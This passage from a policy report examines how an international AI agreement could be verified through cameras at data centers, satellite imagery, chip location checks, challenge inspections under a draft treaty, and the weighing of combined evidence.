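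Cankaya's design is more detailed and assumes a more hostile setting, in which each side is a government working with all its companies. Guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor the perimeter, who enters and leaves, and which devices those people touch. Inspectors examine seals and other equipment at random. Cankaya considers cameras and seals helpful but would not rely on tamper-evident equipment alone, because it is unlikely to fully protect against a highly capable state soon, if ever. People from diverse backgrounds would therefore also guard the equipment and watch one another.

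Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If an H100 costs roughly $30,000, 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, so 1 percent would be $30 million. That would pay for several hundred cameras and a staff of guards, but it also has to cover the much more complex equipment for checking computations. The design is a working draft and doesn't explain how to install the equipment securely.

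### What cameras cannot show

Cameras can't show what the chips compute, which is their most important limitation. A hall of servers looks the same whether it is processing customers' queries or training a prohibited model. Cameras also can't show who is using the chips. A company abroad could rent all 100,000 over the internet without anyone moving them.

Baker and colleagues would check computations with other tools, such as security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic and sensors that measure power use. Cameras can protect such devices from tampering and help enforce a simple limit on computation. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, for example of 128, and making the connections between groups too slow for a large training run. Cameras could then show whether anyone had added a faster cable.

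Cameras can't fully confirm even the chips' location, because they don't show the inside of a closed server. A technician could take a server to a workshop, remove the chips and return it with the case shut. The workshop therefore needs cameras too, and inspectors should include recently repaired servers in their random checks.

### Location checks in chips and software

A chip could also help prove where it is. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send the chip a message, and it replies with a signature made using its secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the time until the reply arrives sets a limit on the distance:

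greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × response time / 2

A reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. The host can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless it extracts the chip's key and puts it in a device near the server.

Timing a chip's replies can show that it is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in. Moving a chip 20 km changes the response time by at most 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. A disconnected chip doesn't reply at all, so the inspector knows that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

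With remote location checks, inspectors don't have to enter the building, and the host reveals only a general location. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well existing chips, including the H100, protect their keys against a determined state. They expect chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop. A separate secure processor, sealed in an enclosure with the existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installing it requires physical access to every chip. Counting chips and monitoring them with cameras require more access than remote checks but could start with existing technology.

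Nvidia already offers a software version, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described a reported earlier requirement that cloud companies in Southeast Asia join a monitoring program to become official partners.

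A program on the customer's servers sends data about the chips to Nvidia, which checks their integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses this data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

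The new requirement is a considerable change because Nvidia originally described the tool as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor power use and errors. The tool was introduced in 2025 and already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that is only about 0.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

Fleet Intelligence is better suited to catching smugglers than to verifying an agreement between rival states. The program runs on computers the customer controls, so a government could order a company to disable it or try to feed it false data. It also doesn't cover chips from other makers, such as Huawei, and China would be unlikely to accept an American company as a neutral inspector. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would also continue to check at customers' sites that its products are where they are allowed to be.

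## Using satellites and cameras together in an agreement

A satellite image can show that an undeclared building looks like a data center, but someone usually has to go inside to find out whether it holds AI chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed public plan for following up on such an image with an inspection. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and a technical body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections.

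### From an image to an inspection

Analysts would start by comparing each declared site with recent images. A site declared to hold 20,000 H100s should have cooling and power equipment for roughly 20 to 30 MW. If the images show enough for 100 MW, the host has to explain the difference.

Any other building that looks like a data center goes on a list of candidates. Most will be ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines or factories, and the host can shorten the list by identifying them.

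Analysts then look for other evidence about the remaining candidates. Utility records may show a steady load, and sales records may show servers or large transformers going to the owner. People who know about a hidden site may also talk, and Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance workers, suppliers' staff and purchasing staff among those likely to know. The draft treaty's plan calls for investigating every place with unusually high power use, which might mean sending inspectors to all of a country's aluminum smelters.

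If a suspicion remains after this, the other state can ask the host about it. Under the draft, the host has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and 5 days to answer. A guilty host could use those days to empty the building, since about 13 trucks with 100 servers each could carry 10,000 H100s. The draft appears to let a state skip the question and request an inspection immediately, which makes sense when the evidence is about chips that the host could move.

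Emptying the building would still leave traces. The host can't remove a substation and a cooling plant in five days, and it would have to explain why an empty hall has 10 MW of working cooling. The host would also need somewhere to put the chips. If the trucks take them to a declared data center, the door cameras there will record the delivery, and their serial numbers won't be on the host's list.

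Evidence from cameras can also guide the satellite search. If a recount finds 10,000 chips missing, analysts know to look for a building with at least 10 MW of power. If the cameras failed one night, analysts can search archived images for buildings that gained cooling equipment shortly before or after that night.

The last step is a suspect-site inspection, which the draft calls a challenge inspection. Inspectors visit an undeclared place because evidence suggests a violation there. Once the council approves the inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another state may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it.

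The draft allows at most 20 such visits a year in each country. In the earlier example of a national search, two rounds of screening left 68 candidates, of which 18 were real. Visiting all 68 would take more than three years, so inspectors would need more evidence to decide where to go first.

### How two clues add up

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst thinks that 1 in 1,000 buildings of a certain kind is a hidden data center. An image of one building shows equipment that is 50 times likelier to appear at a data center than at another building. Power records then show a steady load, which is 5 times likelier at a data center. If the clues are independent, the analyst can multiply them:

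odds after = odds before × 50 × 5 = (1 / 999) × 250 = 250 / 999

Odds of 250 to 999 are a probability of 250 / 1,249, or about 20 percent. Neither clue would have come close alone.

Multiplying the two factors overstates the evidence if both clues have the same cause. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has rows of cooling fans and draws steady power because it runs day and night. Suppose 90 percent of data centers draw steady power, compared with 18 percent of other buildings, which gives the factor of 5. Among other buildings with cooling equipment like a data center's, the share might be 75 percent. Steady power would then be only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 times as likely in a data center as in one of those buildings.

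| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Image | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
| Image and power records, if independent | 250 to 999 | 20% |
| Image and power records, if they overlap as above | 60 to 999 | 5.7% |

An analyst who ignored the overlap between the clues would think the case is more than three times as strong as it really is. A host hiding chips would look for this kind of building, because one innocent explanation can account for several clues at once.

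A clue that has little to do with cooling or electricity, such as a record of chip deliveries to the owner, helps more. If such a record is 20 times more likely for a data center than for another kind of site, it raises the probability to 83 percent in the independent case and 55 percent in the overlapping one. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect combined methods to detect more when the methods are independent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses.

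The starting probability matters as much as the clues. If there were 20 hidden sites among 5 million large buildings, as in the earlier example, the same image and power records would raise the probability that a given building is a hidden site to only about 1 in 1,000, even if the two kinds of records were independent.

Whether a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center justifies a visit depends on how much harm a wasted visit does. Twenty such visits would find four hidden data centers on average. Some of the other 16 would expose factories or military sites unrelated to AI.

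### Acting on the result, or on a refusal

An inspection can find AI chips, an innocent use, or something in between, such as a hall with power and cooling but no servers. For unclear findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses. The inspecting party could ask for clarification, then focus more inspectors, satellites and interviews on the suspicious area, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the host turn off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. Partial penalties would discourage a host from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish fully.

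If the draft treaty's council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the host give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

A country's refusal to allow an inspection is harder to deal with. In February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite images of a site where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The agency demanded an inspection. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the case to the UN Security Council. The images had helped expose a likely violation, and the refusal made it look worse, but the agency still could not inspect the site.

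The draft treaty's council approves inspections only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory without formally refusing one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

Protective actions, by contrast, don't need the council's approval. A state with "credible evidence" of a serious violation may take them as a last resort, and the council reviews them afterwards. A state whose inspection request was vetoed could therefore still claim a right to attack the site. An agreement would be safer if inspections were easier to start than protective actions.

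### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

Researchers disagree about whether an inspectorate should concentrate on data centers or on the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for chips.

The data centers that matter may be too small to find, since a state could scatter its chips across many sites or put them in existing buildings. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, any of which would have enough power for a group of 5,000 H100s. They add that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The point about existing data centers is strong, but the naval example is weak because rivals already watch nuclear-powered ships closely.

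They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. A rule covering every data center above 5 MW would include some that run a government's classified networks and many with no AI chips. Inspectors who got inside would end up looking for AI chips anyway.

Finally, they argue that because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a declared site. Under Baker's hypothetical agreement, states would also report the machines that make the chips.

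The supply-chain argument works much better for future chips than for existing ones, which nobody has tracked from the factory. The best public substitute for that tracking is the tally of owners described earlier, in which Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (22 percent) to a specific company.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips untraced. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. It is also near the upper end of the draft treaty's estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

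A government could hide more than that by taking chips from a company whose holdings are in the tally. But many of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary use at small cloud companies and universities.

The tally is also too imprecise to show on its own that a country is cheating. Suppose analysts estimate that a country has 5 million chips, give or take 10 percent, and the country declares 4.6 million. Hiding 400,000 chips would be a serious violation, but the gap could just as well be an error in the estimate.

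Under the draft treaty's reasoning, the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, so old chips matter even if, as some people object, new production will soon dwarf them. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 10 percent a year, a hidden site with no new supplies would still have 73 percent of its chips after three years. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the surviving chips could train a model that would have needed 20 times the site's original number of chips three years earlier. Partly for this reason, the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

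Scher and Thiergart concede that an international agreement would probably benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips. They also think searching for data centers could be effective if only very large ones mattered, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. Their preference for relying on chip tracking therefore applies mainly when a determined state is cheating. Chip tracking can keep new chips out of hidden sites, but finding chips already there still requires images, records and informants.

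### How much weight to give each tool

Baker and colleagues list satellites, cameras, and inspections for undeclared sites among 15 supplements to their main layers of verification. They put a method in this group if it is very limited in scope or if a state could clearly get around it even when inspectors use it well.

They still see value in such methods, because evading one method can expose a state to detection by another. A state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it, and the company's employees might report the project.

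Krawec's guide for the Federation of American Scientists is more positive in tone but similarly presents satellite imagery as one of several tools for future AI agreements. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can reveal roughly what a rival is doing, such as investing in power plants, but can't reliably reveal what its chips compute.

The draft treaty rates methods by the size of the site. The table gives its ratings for checking another country's declaration.

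| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Monitoring of power use | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Chip sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
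| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgments, not test results. The satellite rating for 1,000 H100s looks generous, since a data center that size has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's. The ratings for whistleblowers are high, although Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of such programs unclear.

The clearest difference is over cameras. The draft would gather nearly all AI chips into declared sites under continuous monitoring, so confirming that they stay there is essential. Baker and colleagues mainly want to verify which models a country trains and runs, which a camera can't show. But they note that if an agreement only capped how many chips each side could own, inspectors would not need to check how the chips were used. They would only need to collect declarations and make sure that no large sites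 were left out. Inspectors would rely much more on satellites and cameras under such a rule.

### What the draft treaty says about both tools

The draft's article on gathering information lets each state use its own "national technical means", which the draft defines to include satellites, aircraft, thermal images and intercepted signals. No state may interfere with another state's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede them. The wording comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and later nuclear treaties, including START, have similar clauses.

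Firing a laser at a satellite's camera would plainly break the promise, and so would hanging camouflage nets over a cooling yard. But many Chinese substations are indoors for ordinary reasons, and a host could claim that its cooling equipment is too. The 1972 treaty dealt with a similar problem by adding that neither side had to change its current construction practices, but the draft has no such sentence. Negotiators could instead require large data centers to keep their cooling equipment visible, which would be easier for new buildings than for old ones.

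Under a separate article, states accept continuous monitoring at every declared site. The article lists six monitoring methods, including "tamper-proof cameras", inspectors, sensors and security features in the chips. The technical body chooses among them, so the draft doesn't guarantee that any site will have cameras. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated equipment and less access for foreign inspectors, which would make cameras especially important. If monitoring can't give enough assurance, the host must switch the chips off.

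Other clauses would give inspectors records to compare with the footage. Each state would have to submit a register of the location, type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Removing a crate of chips without an approved transfer would therefore be a violation, even if the host could later show where it went.

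The timetable is less convincing. The draft gives states 120 days to bring every group of more than 16 H100s into declared sites, but according to its own appendix, finding groups of 16 to 100 could take up to two years. During that time, an inspector who found an unlisted group could not easily tell whether the host had hidden it or missed it.

The largest sites are the most urgent, because a host could move many chips out before the first count. Under the appendix's plan, domestic and international staff would go to the major data centers on the first day, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. States could photograph each other's large sites beforehand so that inspectors would know which buildings to secure first.

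A treaty could also ask the host to make satellite monitoring easier. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes "Cooperative Technical Means" for nuclear arms control, in which states help one another monitor from a distance. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal, says it would reveal a significant build-up without on-site inspections.

In an AI agreement, a host might switch off a declared data center for a day while a satellite took thermal images of the site. Any cooling equipment that stayed warm would presumably be serving something else, perhaps an undeclared hall next door. Cameras would still be needed, because a satellite can't count chips through a roof even when the host cooperates.

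States could rehearse using satellites and cameras together before signing an agreement. In March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research simulated an inspection to confirm that a military site held no nuclear warheads. *Use of Satellite Imagery in Support of On-site Inspections* (Shin, Bedenko and Podvig, 2023) describes how the exercise tested the use of commercial satellite images to support the inspectors. A similar exercise at a real data center would need only the owner's consent.

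### Whose images to believe

A government that finds a suspicious building with a spy satellite may not want to show the picture, because it would reveal how much detail the satellite can capture. In 2019, President Trump posted a sharp image of an Iranian launch site, and within days amateur satellite trackers had worked out which American spy satellite took it.

The draft treaty makes this problem worse because its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If the United States gave the body a secret image of a Chinese site, China would get a copy. The same clause is also in tension with the draft's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities.

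A government can avoid exposing its satellite by giving inspectors only the location and letting them buy a commercial image. This works if the evidence is visible at about 30 cm resolution, as rows of large cooling fans are, but not if the suspicion depends on finer detail or an intercepted message.

Commercial images also help expose forged ones. A state might alter an image to get inspectors into a rival's military base, or to make its own working site look closed. In 2014, Russia's defense ministry published satellite images to support its account of the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The investigative group Bellingcat compared the ministry's images with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry had misdated and altered its own.

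Inspectors could make the same comparison by ordering images from companies in two countries. A company could also sign its images digitally, as the IAEA's cameras do, but a signature added on the ground would not rule out changes made before signing. Forged images are a greater risk for an inspectorate that depends on governments for its leads. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

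A genuine image can mislead too. In February 2003, the United States showed the UN Security Council satellite images of an Iraqi munitions site as evidence that Iraq was clearing out banned weapons before an inspection. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, replied that the movements could just as easily have been routine. An inspectorate should therefore have its own analysts who can see the original images as well as the accuser's labels.

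Governments can also cut off the supply of commercial images. In March 2025, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing through a government program. The restrictions on images of the Middle East in 2026 are another example. Neither case concerned data centers, but both show that a government can restrict images for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement.

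The draft's ban on interference protects monitoring by states but doesn't clearly cover images that the technical body buys. A treaty could close this gap by forbidding members to block sales to inspectors. Inspectors could also sign contracts in several countries and store regular images of every large site, so that if they were suddenly cut off, they would lose access to new images but still have a record of what was there before.
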